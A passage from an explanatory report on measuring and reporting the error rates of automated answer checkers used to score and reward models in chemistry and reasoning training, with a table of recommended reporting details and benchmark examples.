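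The audit's "false-accept rate" of 2.0% (2 wrong answers among 101 accepted ones) is one minus the precision, not the false-positive rate defined earlier. Estimating the usual error rates also requires knowing what share of all answers the checker accepts. If it accepts half of them, the audit implies a false-negative rate of about 2.6%. If it accepted only 10% and the same shares of its verdicts were wrong, the false-negative rate would be about 19%, because it would reject many more answers.

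Showing that a checker is very reliable takes many reviews. Even if reviewers find no errors in 300 verdicts, the true error rate could be as high as 1%. At ten minutes per answer, those reviews would take one expert 50 hours. The results also go out of date as training changes the model, so a project should repeat the review on answers from the end of the run.

### What should a report say about its checker?

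Gupta and Joshi propose a list of details that every training study should publish. The first four rows of the table are based on their list, and the last three add details needed for chemistry.

| Subject | What to state |
| --- | --- |
| Checker | Name, version and settings, including the prompt of a language model and the method of extracting answers |
| Error rates | False-positive and false-negative rates with intervals, measured on the model's own answers, and the share of answers that gave no verdict |
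| Training | Error rates at the start and end, a trusted score alongside the reward, and which checker produced the final scores |
| References | How many reference answers experts checked, and how many were wrong |
| Molecules | Toolkit and version, and the treatment of stereochemistry, tautomers, charges, salts and isotopes |
| Reactions | Matching rule, treatment of reagents, list of purchasable compounds, and the training data of any predictor |
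| Measurements | Units, tolerance, and the estimated noise in the reference values |

Readers can use the checker's error rates to correct a score for its mistakes. Releasing the individual verdicts takes almost no effort and lets others look for mistakes that the developers missed.

A chemistry benchmark should also separate different kinds of failure. *MolQuest* (2026), which asks models to work out molecular structures from experimental data, reports separate percentages for exact matches, valid SMILES strings and correct molecular formulas. It also reports the average similarity between wrong answers and the reference answers. This average can fall when a model improves, because near misses that become exact matches are no longer counted in it, leaving only the worse answers.

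The method of extracting answers can reverse a result. Zouak and colleagues asked models to recognise 347 true theorems. Their original software took the last "true" or "false" anywhere in a response as the answer, even if the model had run out of space in the middle of its reasoning. By that rule, the untrained model recognised 86% of the theorems and the best of the trained models 69%. When they counted only responses that committed to an answer, the untrained model scored 27% and the trained one 65%.
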